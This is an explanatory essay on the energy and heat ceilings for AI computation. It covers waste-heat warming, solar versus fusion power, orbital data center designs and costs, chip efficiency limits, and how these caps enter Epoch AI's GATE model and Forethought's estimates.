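Wind is an indirect form of solar energy, since sunlight drives it by heating some places more than others. Beyond this Brief Anomaly's *What is the potential for renewable energy* (2016) puts the natural flow of wind energy at about a hundredth of that of direct sunlight. Clean Power Research estimates that wind could supply about twice present primary energy use, a sixth of its estimate for solar panels. Geothermal power does not depend on the Sun, but only about 47 TW of heat flows out of the Earth's interior, spread over the whole surface. People could extract heat stored in hot rock faster than it flows out, but only until the rock cools.

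Fuels are a store of energy, so they limit how long a given level of power can last but set no fixed limit on the power itself. Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's remaining coal, oil and natural gas at about 640,000 exajoules, most of it coal. That would last about a thousand years at today's rate of energy use. If people burned it at the rate sunlight delivers energy to the Earth, it would run out in six weeks. Their figure for uranium is only 5,600 exajoules, nine years of the world's energy use, because today's reactors use less than 1% of the energy in uranium. Reactors that turn the rest into usable fuel could extend this many times over.

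Fusion, which joins light atoms, is the one fuel-based source that could outlast everything else on this list. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen, holds 15.8 trillion exajoules, enough to match all the sunlight reaching the Earth for almost three million years. Their estimate assumes reactors that burn deuterium alone. Most fusion companies are working on an easier reaction that also needs tritium, which they would have to make from lithium, and none sells electricity yet. If fusion becomes practical, people could in principle generate more power on Earth than the Sun delivers to it. Unlike sunlight, fusion would add heat that the planet does not already receive and would have to radiate to space.

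## Waste heat on Earth and computing in orbit

Data centers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Their chips store almost none of the energy, so it soon ends up in the air or in cooling water. Piping the heat to nearby houses only delays its release outdoors, because the houses lose it too. More efficient chips do more computation per joule, but they still turn that energy into heat.

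The planet can get rid of this heat only by radiating it to space as infrared light. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, the power an object radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If people released heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, the planet would have to radiate 1% more, so its absolute temperature would rise by about a quarter of 1%. From the current average surface temperature of about 288 K (15°C), that is a rise of about 0.7°C.

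### Power sources that add heat

Fossil fuels, uranium and the deuterium in seawater hold energy that would otherwise stay stored for millions of years, so using them adds heat to the planet. Power stations that use these fuels also release waste heat, in addition to the heat from the electricity they deliver. A nuclear reactor that turns 33% of its heat into electricity releases about two units of heat at the plant for each unit that a data center later releases.

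Solar power mostly moves heat that sunlight would have produced anyway. A panel turns about a fifth of the light that hits it into electricity, which warms a data center instead of the ground. The energy in wind and falling water also turns into heat through friction if nobody uses it. *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions* (Steiglechner, 2018) therefore concludes that a switch to renewable energy, without nuclear power, would remove the climate effect of waste heat however much energy people used.

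Unlike solar power collected on the ground, solar power collected in space and beamed down uses sunlight that would mostly have missed the Earth. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, count it as added heat, like the heat from fusion.

Solar panels on land add some heat because they are darker than much of the ground they cover. The heat added per unit of electricity is the drop in reflectivity divided by the panel's efficiency. If sand reflects 35% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, the panel absorbs an extra 25% of the sunlight. At 20% efficiency, it adds 1.25 units of heat for each unit of electricity.

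| Source of electricity | Heat added to the planet per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 33% efficient | 3 |
| Coal, or a future fusion plant, 40% efficient | 2.5 |
| Natural gas, 50% efficient | 2 |
| Solar panels on sand that reflects 35% | 1.25 |
| Solar power beamed from space | a little over 1 |
| Solar panels on grass that reflects 20% | 0.5 |
| Wind and hydropower | about 0 |

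Solar farms on the brightest deserts thus add more than half as much heat as gas plants generating the same amount of electricity. The figures for panels are slightly too high because the air absorbs some reflected light on its way out to space. Over dark forest or open sea, panels can reflect more light than the surface they cover, which would cool the planet.

Balbi and Lingam overstate this effect for panels covering the whole planet. They assume that perfectly black panels would absorb all of the 30% of sunlight that Earth now reflects, adding about 100 watts per square meter. But clouds and air reflect about three-quarters of that light before it reaches the ground, so panels beneath the clouds cannot absorb it. Panels that reflected 10% of the light reaching them would absorb about 6.5 watts per square meter more than the surface does now.

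### One percent of absorbed sunlight

Radiative forcing is a change in the Earth's heat balance, measured in watts per square meter of its surface. Humanity uses 20 TW of primary energy, which is about 0.04 watts per square meter when spread over the Earth's 510 million km². Balbi and Lingam compare this with 2.7 watts per square meter from the greenhouse gases that people have added, which is nearly 70 times as much.

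One percent of absorbed sunlight is about 1,220 TW, or 2.4 watts per square meter of Earth's surface. That is 60 times humanity's present energy use and nearly equal to today's greenhouse forcing. The IPCC's 2021 report put the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide at about 3.9 watts per square meter, so the 1% level is about 60% of that. The 1% level is a convenient benchmark, and the GATE model of AI and the economy also uses a 1% heat cap.

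The warming depends on feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea. The simple calculation of 0.7°C leaves these out. Balbi and Lingam's version of it is:

**warming = 288 K × [(1 + heat ÷ 238)^¼ − 1]**

Heat is in watts per square meter, and 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs in the same units. The last column of the table includes feedbacks by scaling from the IPCC's estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C.

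| Heat released | Forcing (watts per square meter) | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (all energy use today) | 0.04 | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| 1,000 TW | 2.0 | 0.6°C | 1.5°C |
| 1,220 TW (1% of absorbed sunlight) | 2.4 | 0.7°C | 1.8°C |
| 2,000 TW | 3.9 | 1.2°C | 3.0°C |

In Steiglechner's climate models, the 0.034 watts per square meter of heat that people released in 2010 causes 0.010°C to 0.016°C of warming. At that rate, 2.4 watts per square meter would cause 0.7°C to 1.1°C, near the lower end of the range in the table. A tenfold rise in today's heat added another 0.1°C to 0.2°C in the same models, which scales to 0.8°C to 1.6°C for 2.4 watts per square meter.

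This warming would add to the warming from greenhouse gases. But it would be easier to reverse, because the heat stops when people switch off the machines, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

Covering the whole planet with solar panels would add more heat than the 1% benchmark but far less than generating the same electricity with fusion. The panels would generate about 19,000 TW of electricity and add 6.5 watts of heat per square meter, 1.7 times the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Fusion plants with an efficiency of 40% would release 93 watts per square meter to generate the same amount of electricity.

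### Panels across a desert

Solar panels covering 20% of the Sahara, or about 1.8 million km², would receive 450 TW of sunlight at an average of 250 watts per square meter. If the panels reflected 10% of that light and the sand had reflected 35%, the planet would absorb an extra 110 TW, a global average forcing of 0.2 watts per square meter. This would warm the planet by between 0.06°C and 0.17°C. At 20% efficiency, the panels could generate about 90 TW, roughly 27 times the world's electricity use.

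Conditions in the desert itself are harder to predict. Balbi and Lingam cite studies in which solar panels warmed their surroundings and others in which they cooled them, and they expect large uncertainties for very large installations. The studies may disagree partly because some of the energy that panels absorb is sent elsewhere as electricity. A panel on sand absorbs 62 watts per square meter more than the sand did, but it sends away up to 50 as electricity, so the desert keeps only about 12. A panel on grass absorbs 25 more than the grass did and sends away the same 50, so the grassland loses heat. Winds, rainfall and heat trapped under the panels at night would all change the result, and working out how they interact requires a climate model.

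### Published limits on heat

Some writers set a fixed cap on heat, and others calculate when growth in energy use would warm Earth to a dangerous temperature. The best-known fixed cap is from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999). To estimate how many tiny robots could operate on Earth at once, he capped their total heat at 10^15 watts, or 1,000 TW. He called this estimate "fairly liberal" and based it partly on speculation by climatologists that 2,000 TW might melt the polar ice caps. That much heat would produce the same forcing as doubled carbon dioxide.

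Freitas then divided the cap by the heat such robots would give off, about 10 million watts per cubic meter. This gave about 100 billion kilograms of working machines, or 10 kg and 100 kW for each of 10 billion people. He also mentioned a stricter cap of 10 TW, about what humanity used at the time, for people who want to better protect the present environment. Today's economy already uses more than that. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), he named heat as one of the limits on how fast self-replicating machines could consume the living world.

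Freitas argued that engineers could not use giant sunshades to get around the cap, because the shades would devastate plant life or the climate. This seems too strong for a cap of 1,000 TW, since a shade that offset that much heat would have to block less than 1% of sunlight, which would hardly affect plants. His objection is stronger for heat at ten or twenty times the cap. He also calculated that removing every greenhouse gas would raise the cap by at most a factor of 10 to 20, and would ruin the climate the cap is meant to protect.

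Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who warned as early as 1969 that heat from human energy use would rival the heat Earth receives from the Sun in less than two hundred years if that use kept growing at the same rate.

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson made a more cautious version of the argument in 2008, which Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* quotes. He assumed that the population levels off at 9 billion by 2100 and that rich countries' use of non-renewable energy grows 1% a year. He also assumed that poorer countries' use grows about 5% a year until they catch up in the mid-22nd century, and 1% after that. Under these assumptions, waste heat warms the planet by 3°C in about 320 years and by 10°C in about 450, even if carbon dioxide emissions stop. A 3°C rise takes 2,000 to 5,000 TW, depending on feedbacks, or 100 to 250 times present energy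 use.

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy assumed faster growth in energy use, at 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. The Earth's surface would then reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy says this is "in no way meant to be taken as a prediction" and uses it to show that such growth must end. Nachtrieb and Smith also set their heat limit at the boiling point, but *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it got that hot.

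Murphy's comparison of waste heat with climate change contains a slip. He gives waste heat as 0.1 watts per square meter and says that the heat imbalance from climate change, about 1 watt per square meter, is ten times larger. But he divides waste heat by the area of the Earth's disc, while the imbalance is divided by the area of its whole surface, which is four times as large. Per square meter of surface, waste heat in 2000 was about 0.03 watts, and the imbalance was nearly 40 times larger. At his growth rate, correcting this delays the date when the two are equal by about 60 years, to around 2160, which is still "next century", as he says.

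Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds to estimate when a planet would stop being habitable. The lower is 6°C, which might be enough to cause a collapse of biodiversity. The higher is 42°C, when water vapor rises so high that the planet could start losing its oceans. They conclude that if energy use grew 1% a year, starting from about 0.7 TW in 1800, a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Their formula gives 6°C of warming after about 960 years and 42°C after about 1,190.

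They calculate that a civilization could reach at most 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale before its planet became uninhabitable. That limit can't be right, because it corresponds to only 320 to 1,000 TW, which would cause 0.2°C to 0.6°C of warming by their own formula. Reaching the 42°C threshold would take about 91,000 TW, or 1.1 on the scale.

All these dates depend on energy use growing for centuries, which is the weakest assumption. In 2008 the blog post *limits to clean energy* put the forcing from waste heat at about a third of a watt per square meter if everyone used energy at American rates, or about a seventh of the 1% benchmark. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) models the economy as well as the heat and finds that waste heat either never limits growth or does so in a few hundred years, depending on the parameters. People can substitute other things for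 energy, so an economy of a given size does not need a fixed amount of it.

AI weakens one reason for expecting energy use to level off, which is that a person can heat only so many rooms and drive only so many miles. The number of computers need not depend on the number of people. Even so, AI would reach the heat limit only if someone would pay for 60 times humanity's present energy use.

### Heat near the machines

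Waste heat matters sooner in places that use a lot of energy. *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (Flanner, 2009) estimated that heat from non-renewable energy averaged 0.028 watts per square meter worldwide, 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. According to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, the regional figures are up to 40% of the local forcing from carbon dioxide.

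Flanner put present waste heat and projections for 2040 and 2100 into a global climate model. In one scenario for 2100, whole continents warmed by 0.4°C to 0.9°C, but the present and 2040 amounts had no significant effect at that scale. Temperatures rose significantly only in the model's grid cells where the heat exceeded 3 watts per square meter.

Data centers are unlikely to reach that level outside their immediate surroundings. At full power, Colossus 2 would release 3 watts per square meter averaged over a square about 18 km on a side. Reaching the same level over a square 100 km on a side would take 30 GW, more than half the power of all the world's data centers in 2025. If gas plants with 50% efficiency supplied the 100 GW buildout in the United States, the data centers and plants together would add about 0.025 watts per square meter over the lower 48 states. That is about 6% of Flanner's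 figure for the country.

### A 1 GW data center in orbit

Freitas thought technology could avoid the heat limit in the long run only by moving into space. Computers in orbit can run on sunlight that would have missed the Earth, release most of their heat to space and send only data down. They also need no land or grid connection.

The best orbit for computing in space is a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which passes over the line between day and night and keeps satellites in sunlight almost all the time. According to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google, 2025), a panel there receives up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one at middle latitudes on Earth. The ratio is the same for a solar farm in Pennsylvania, with a 17% capacity factor, and about five for a farm in a sunny place, with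 a 25% capacity factor.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume that solar cells are 22% efficient and fill 90% of the panel, so each square meter of panel turns 1,361 watts of sunlight into 269 watts of electricity. At that rate, a station in this orbit would need 3.7 km² of panels, a square 1.9 km on a side, to supply 1 GW to its computers. A site on the ground would need about 20 km² of 20%-efficient panels and 16 GWh of batteries to supply the same power.

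The station must also get rid of 1 GW of heat. There is no air or water to carry it away, so radiators have to emit it as infrared light. Each square meter of surface emits:

**power = 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴**

T is the radiator's absolute temperature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, and 0.9 is a typical emissivity for a good radiator, meaning that it emits 90% of the theoretical maximum. A flat radiator emits from both faces. In low orbit, each face also absorbs about 50 watts per square meter of infrared light from Earth, and the table's figures are net of this heat.

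| Radiator temperature | Net heat emitted by both faces (watts per square meter) | Radiator area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 27°C | 720 | 1.4 km² |
| 60°C | 1,150 | 0.9 km² |
| 90°C | 1,670 | 0.6 km² |

The radiators are therefore smaller than the solar panels, which cool themselves by radiating from their own surfaces. Cooling is still hard because the heat has to move from chips a few centimeters across to much larger radiators. At 60°C, a 1 kW chip needs almost a square meter of radiator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want to move the heat with as few moving parts as possible, since nobody will be there to replace a pump. They list heat management among their unsolved problems.

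### Google's design and its rivals

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) describes three companies' plans. Google has Project Suncatcher, for which its team has published detailed calculations and test results. Starcloud is developing satellites that carry GPUs, and SpaceX has outlined large constellations of solar-powered data centers.

A single structure with square kilometers of panels would not fit on any rocket, so robots or astronauts would have to assemble it in space. Google instead proposes many smaller satellites that fly close together. Its example has 81 satellites within 1 km of a central one, at an altitude of 650 km. The distance between neighbors varies between about 100 and 200 meters as they orbit. Google's team estimates that one of SpaceX's newer Starlink satellites has 28 kW of panels. With that much power per satellite, the group would have 2.3 MW, and a 1 GW station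 would need about 36,000 satellites, or 440 such groups.

The satellites have to fly this close because AI chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data. Links between today's commercial satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, and Google's design needs about 10,000. Laser light spreads out as it travels, so halving the distance makes the received signal four times as strong. The stronger signal at short distances lets ordinary data center equipment send many channels at once. Google's laboratory test carried 800 gigabits per second each way, or 1,600 in total, about a sixth of the target.

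Other designs reduce the need for lasers or use them differently. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a single long satellite whose panels combine solar cells, chips and radiators, with copper links half a meter long. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes putting large groups of satellites in dawn-dusk orbits and using a separate constellation, closer to users, to handle small jobs and relay data.

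Radiation in orbit can damage chips or flip bits in their calculations. Google tested its Trillium TPU, an AI chip, in a proton beam. Behind shielding, a chip in this orbit would receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, and no chip failed permanently at doses up to 15,000 rad.

Flipped bits are a bigger concern. The team saw about one undetected error for every 17 rad, which would mean nine per chip per year in orbit. For a chip that answers one request a second, that is about one error per 3 million requests, which the team considers acceptable. Training is more demanding because thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks. With 10,000 chips, an undetected error would occur about every six minutes. The team says the effect on training needs more study.

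Technicians can replace failed chips on Earth, but in orbit the simplest solution is to launch spares, which adds weight and cost. Laser links to the ground also need improvement, because clouds and turbulent air disturb the beams. The fastest test so far, by NASA in 2023, reached 200 gigabits per second.

### The cost of launching it

If each satellite weighed 575 kg, like the newer Starlinks, the 1 GW station would weigh about 20,500 tonnes. Launching it would cost $74 billion at the current price of $3,600 per kilogram, or $4.1 billion at $200. The real station would probably be heavier, since Starlink satellites do not carry racks of AI chips or radiators to cool them.

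Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the launch cost with the price of electricity. Spread over a satellite's five-year life, launching 1 kW of Starlink's solar power costs $14,700 a year today and would cost $810 if the launch price fell to $200 per kilogram. Data centers in the United States pay $570 to $3,000 a year for each kilowatt that reaches their computers. The comparison understates the cost of orbit, because the price of electricity includes the cost of the power plant, whereas the launch cost excludes the satellite. Aschenbrenner also estimates that power is only about a tenth of the cost of an AI data center. Avoiding a wait of several years for a grid connection may be worth more to companies than cheaper power.

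The team expects launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035. SpaceX's price has fallen about 20% each time the total mass it had launched doubled. When its Falcon Heavy rocket entered service, the price was $1,800 per kilogram and the company had launched 400 tonnes. If that trend continued, the price would reach $200 after another 370,000 tonnes. That would take about 1,800 flights of Starship, its much larger new rocket, or 180 a year for ten years. If SpaceX launched about 70% less mass than that, the price would be $300.

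This forecast depends heavily on its starting point, as the team acknowledges. SpaceX has launched several thousand tonnes since Falcon Heavy's first flight, mostly its own Starlink satellites. If the price had followed the same curve, it would already be below $900 per kilogram, but the team's figure for today's Falcon 9 is $3,600. The decline may resume with Starship. The team estimates that Starship would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram if it used each rocket once, $60 if it used the parts ten times and $15 if it used them a hundred times. Fuel alone costs about $8. With ten uses, a customer would pay less than $250 even at SpaceX's highest estimated profit margin, so the $200 price depends mainly on whether SpaceX can reuse Starship many times.

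Even 180 launches a year would carry too little to replace the data centers on the ground. At the same weight per watt as Starlink satellites, 55 GW of data centers in orbit would weigh about 1.1 million tonnes. Launching replacements every five years would take about 1,130 Starship flights a year, each carrying 200 tonnes.

### How much fits in low orbit

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that the dawn-dusk band in low orbit has room for terawatts of computing. The spacing in their 81-satellite example supports this, with about 1.5 MW of panels for each square kilometer of the orbital plane it occupies. At 650 km the orbit is about 44,000 km long, so a ring 100 km tall with the same spacing would have about 6 TW of panels, almost twice the world's electricity use. It would need about 230 million satellites, and replacing them every five years would take about 360 Starship launches a day.

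Computing in low orbit would still heat the Earth slightly. At an altitude of 650 km, the Earth fills about 29% of the directions in which a satellite can radiate, so roughly a quarter of the heat from its radiators goes toward the planet. For 6 TW of computing, that is about 1.5 TW, or 0.003 watts per square meter averaged over the Earth's surface. It would take nearly 5,000 TW of computing in low orbit for this heat to reach 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, far more than the band could hold at this spacing. Higher orbits have more room and send less heat to the Earth, but satellites there cost more to launch, and signals take longer to travel between them and the ground.

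## How much computation each ceiling allows

One terawatt for a year is about 3.15 × 10^19 joules, enough for about 3 × 10^31 FLOP at the present sustained efficiency of about 10^12 FLOP per joule. Engineers could still improve that efficiency a lot, so the total depends heavily on the chips assumed as well as the power ceiling.

### FLOP per joule today

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The R200, which Nvidia is bringing into volume production in 2026, reaches about 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers, according to Sharma. Much of the difference comes from precision. A simple multiplier circuit combines each digit of one number with each digit of the other, much like multiplication by hand, so in theory a 4-bit multiplication takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. The R200's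 figure also counts operations the chip skips because one number is zero.

Both figures are peaks. Sustained efficiency is lower mainly because moving numbers takes more energy than multiplying them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that fetching one bit from a separate memory chip uses about 5 picojoules. Fetching a single 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations. AI software reduces the number of fetches by reusing each number many times once it is on the chip, but it cannot avoid them altogether.

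The R200's peak efficiency, in operations per joule, is no higher than that of its predecessor, the B200, because power per chip rose from about 1 kW to about 2 kW. But its memory delivers 22 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for the B200, so its sustained efficiency can still be higher.

### The limit for the present type of chip

Nearly all of today's processors use a transistor technology called CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could ever become by adding up the two largest costs of a 4-bit operation, which are switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

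**energy per FLOP = (heat per switch × switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × wires × voltage²)**

A wire's capacitance is how much charge it takes up at a given voltage. The number of wires equals the number of switches, because each switching transistor has to charge at least one wire.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
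| Switches (and wires) per 4-bit FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per meter | 2 × 10^-11 farads | 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The lowest estimate of the number of switches assumes a bare 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, about a tenth of which switch at a time. The highest assumes ten times as many transistors, to include those that control the calculation, and that all of them switch. Voltages as low as 0.036 V are possible in theory, but a chip at that voltage would make so many errors that correcting them would probably cancel the energy savings.

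If every quantity is at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, each of the two costs is about 5 × 10^-17 joules, and the chip performs 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and found an average of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Their figure is lower because one of the two costs is usually well above its middle value, and the larger cost makes up most of the sum. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so the limit could plausibly be anywhere from 10^15 to 2 × 10^16.

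At 16-bit precision the same estimate is 2.9 × 10^14, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, so it would take about 21 years to improve by that factor if the trend held.

The estimate is optimistic because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, while moving data to and from memory uses much of the energy in today's chips. It is also a limit on only one technology. Other designs could beat it, such as chips that calculate inside their memory, analog chips, and chips that send data as light.

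The rest of this section rounds the chip limit to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, which is 5,000 times the present sustained figure. Better hardware accounts for a factor of only about 200. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers adds a factor of 16, and the remaining factor of about 1.5 comes from the gap between sustained and peak efficiency, along with rounding. Claims that chips can improve 200 times or 5,000 times may therefore rely on the same paper.

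### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. The minimum is proportional to temperature and is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 27°C, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits at that temperature.

Converting this into FLOP requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, 6,000 times the chip limit.

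Real chips would probably fall well short of that. Their circuits overwrite many intermediate results, and a multiplication that erased 100 bits would lower the limit to about 3 × 10^18. According to Ho and colleagues, storing a bit reliably also takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, and ordinary chips turn all of that energy into heat every time they switch.

Today's hardware is much further from Landauer's minimum. Gurses puts the energy of one switching event in 2023 at 0.65 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), about 230,000 times that minimum. The supercomputer El Capitan uses the energy of 400 such events for each bit of its results. Even so, the energy per logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, and Gurses attributes only about five of them to smaller components.

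Reversible computing could in principle go beyond the Landauer limit. A reversible circuit avoids erasing its intermediate results and recovers most of the energy it uses, but it must run more slowly to waste less, so doing the same work in the same time would take more chips. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because it is very hard to build with CMOS.

### The ceilings converted to computation

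The table assumes that all the power reaches computing equipment used only for AI. A PUE of 1.3 would lower every figure by about a quarter.

| Ceiling | Average power | FLOP per year at 10^12 FLOP per joule | FLOP per year at 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centers, 2025 | 17 GW | 5 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^33 |
| All data centers, 2025 | 55 GW | 1.7 × 10^30 | 9 × 10^33 |
| US electricity | 506 GW | 1.6 × 10^31 | 8 × 10^34 |
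| China's electricity | 1,184 GW | 3.7 × 10^31 | 1.9 × 10^35 |
| World electricity | 3.3 TW | 1.0 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^35 |
| World primary energy | 20 TW | 6 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^36 |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1,220 TW | 4 × 10^34 | 1.9 × 10^38 |
| All sunlight striking the Earth | 173,000 TW | 5 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^40 |

Sharma estimates that the largest training runs of 2026 take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Each would use 83 GWh of electricity at 10^12 FLOP per joule, about as much as Estonia uses in four days. At that efficiency, the AI-focused data centers of 2025 could have done the computation of 1,800 such runs in a year.

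The rows for primary energy and sunlight are too high, because neither source turns entirely into electricity. Power stations could make only about 8.7 TW from the world's present energy supply, less than half the figure in the table. Panels with 30% efficiency over all land and sea would produce about 28,000 TW, about a sixth of the figure in the table.

Better chips could increase computation more than reaching the next few power ceilings would. Today's data centers, refitted with chips at the limit, would do about 14 times as much computation in a year as today's chips could do with all of humanity's primary energy. An estimate based on today's efficiency and a very large power supply can therefore be lower than one based on much better chips and a modest power supply.

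### The heat cap in the GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI could change the world economy. In the model, spending on chips and research lets AI do a growing share of human work, which increases output and pays for more chips. Epoch AI caps computation at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year because computers give off heat and the planet can get rid of only so much.

Epoch AI derived the cap by multiplying Ho and colleagues' limit on FLOP per joule by 1% of the heat the Earth gives off. It estimated that heat at 5 × 10^24 joules a year, 1% of which averages about 1,600 TW. One passage in its paper uses 4 × 10^15 FLOP per joule and 1% of the solar energy the Earth receives, while another uses 5 × 10^15 and 1% of the heat the Earth gives off. The difference hardly matters, since 1% of the sunlight striking the Earth is 1,730 TW, which is close to 1,600 TW.

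Epoch AI's heat estimate is too high because it treats the Earth as a perfect radiator at 300 K. Air absorbs most of the heat that the surface emits and radiates it to space from colder altitudes, so the Earth actually gives off about 122,000 TW, or 3.9 × 10^24 joules a year. The 1,600 TW is therefore 1.3% of the total, which would warm the planet by about 2.4°C if all of it were added heat. Epoch AI also made an arithmetic error, since its stated temperature and radius would give 7.4 × 10^24 joules a year. These errors matter less than the choice of 1%, which is a judgment about how much warming people would accept.

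| Case | Average power | FLOP per joule | Cap (FLOP per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 TW, about today's energy use | 1.6 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^34 |
| Default | 1,600 TW, 1% of the Earth's heat | 4 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^38 |
| High | 160,000 TW, all of the Earth's heat | 10^17 | 5 × 10^41 |

The high cap is about six million times the low one. Power accounts for a factor of 10,000 and chip efficiency for a factor of about 600, so uncertainty about the power ceiling matters more than uncertainty about chips. The high case is not possible on a planet where people live, because it needs almost six times the electricity that 30%-efficient solar panels covering all land and sea would produce. Releasing that much heat from fusion would roughly double the heat the Earth has to radiate.

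The default cap isn't a firm limit either, because it assumes that each joule used for computing adds a joule of heat to the planet. Solar panels add much less heat per joule over most kinds of ground, so AI running on them could exceed the cap without causing as much warming as the cap assumes.

In the model, the cap takes effect gradually. If companies own enough hardware to perform Q FLOP a year and the cap is C, they can use:

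**usable computation = Q ÷ (Q ÷ C + 1)**

When hardware capacity is a tenth of the cap, 91% of that capacity can be used, and when it equals the cap, half can be used. Adding hardware never raises usable computation above the cap. The cap doesn't limit software improvements, because Epoch AI counts them separately as a multiplier on each FLOP, up to 10,000 by default.

The cap would affect only an economy far larger than today's. At the best price the model allows, 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar, enough hardware to reach the cap would cost about $2,000 trillion, or roughly 18 times the world's annual output. Epoch AI assumes that hardware loses 30% of its value each year, so making up that loss would cost another $600 trillion a year.

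By Epoch AI's central assumption, training an AI that can do every human job takes about 3 × 10^36 FLOP with 2025 software. Computers running at the cap would finish that in six days. Epoch AI also assumes that AI needs about 10^24 FLOP a year to replace one worker at the hardest tasks. At that rate, the same computers could do the work of 200 trillion people, about 55,000 for every worker alive. Either assumption could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more, but the cap would still allow AI to do all the work people do now.

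### Forethought's five orders of magnitude

Forethought, a research organization, estimated in a note that AI has room to grow by about 12 orders of magnitude from software, 6 from chip technology, and 5 from producing more chips and powering them with energy collected on Earth before it reaches physical limits. The note supports the argument in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) that AI could speed up its own development by improving software, chip designs and chip production.

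The last figure is also a power ceiling, expressed as a multiple of current power use. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise about 100-fold, to 10% to 30%. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, which Forethought describes as about five orders of magnitude.

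The two factors fit together only if both refer to electricity, but "energy capture" could also mean primary energy. The total would be about 10,000 TW if it means electricity and 60,000 TW if it means primary energy. Forethought next estimates that collecting all the Sun's output would add another factor of a billion. This suggests primary energy, because the Sun emits about 6 billion times 60,000 TW but almost 40 billion times 10,000 TW.

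On that reading, the calculation multiplies AI's share of electricity by the growth in primary energy, which is mostly fuel. Since solar panels produce electricity directly, a rise from 20 TW of primary energy to 60,000 TW of solar power would increase the world's electricity about 18,000 times. AI's power could then grow almost two million times instead of 300,000.

However, solar panels could not realistically supply 60,000 TW. That would take panels with 64% efficiency on every square meter of land and sea, while the best laboratory cell in 2020 reached 39% without concentrated light. The 60,000 TW figure is also about three times the increase that Shulman estimated in Reflective Disequilibrium (2020).

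Forethought also started from an outdated assumption that AI used 10% to 20% of data centers' electricity. By 2025 AI used about 30%, or 0.5% of the world's electricity, so its use would now have to grow only 20- to 60-fold to reach 10% to 30% of the world's total.

The table starts from the 17 GW that AI-focused data centers drew in 2025 and keeps Forethought's assumption that AI could get 10% to 30% of all electricity.

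| Where the panels go | Total electricity | AI's part | Growth from 17 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of land, with today's technology | 9 TW | 0.9–2.7 TW | 50–160 times |
| All land, 20% efficiency | 5,500 TW | 550–1,650 TW | 32,000–97,000 times |
| All land and sea, 30% efficiency | 28,000 TW | 2,800–8,400 TW | 160,000–490,000 times |
| Forethought's 3,000 times primary energy | 60,000 TW | 6,000–18,000 TW | 350,000–1,060,000 times |

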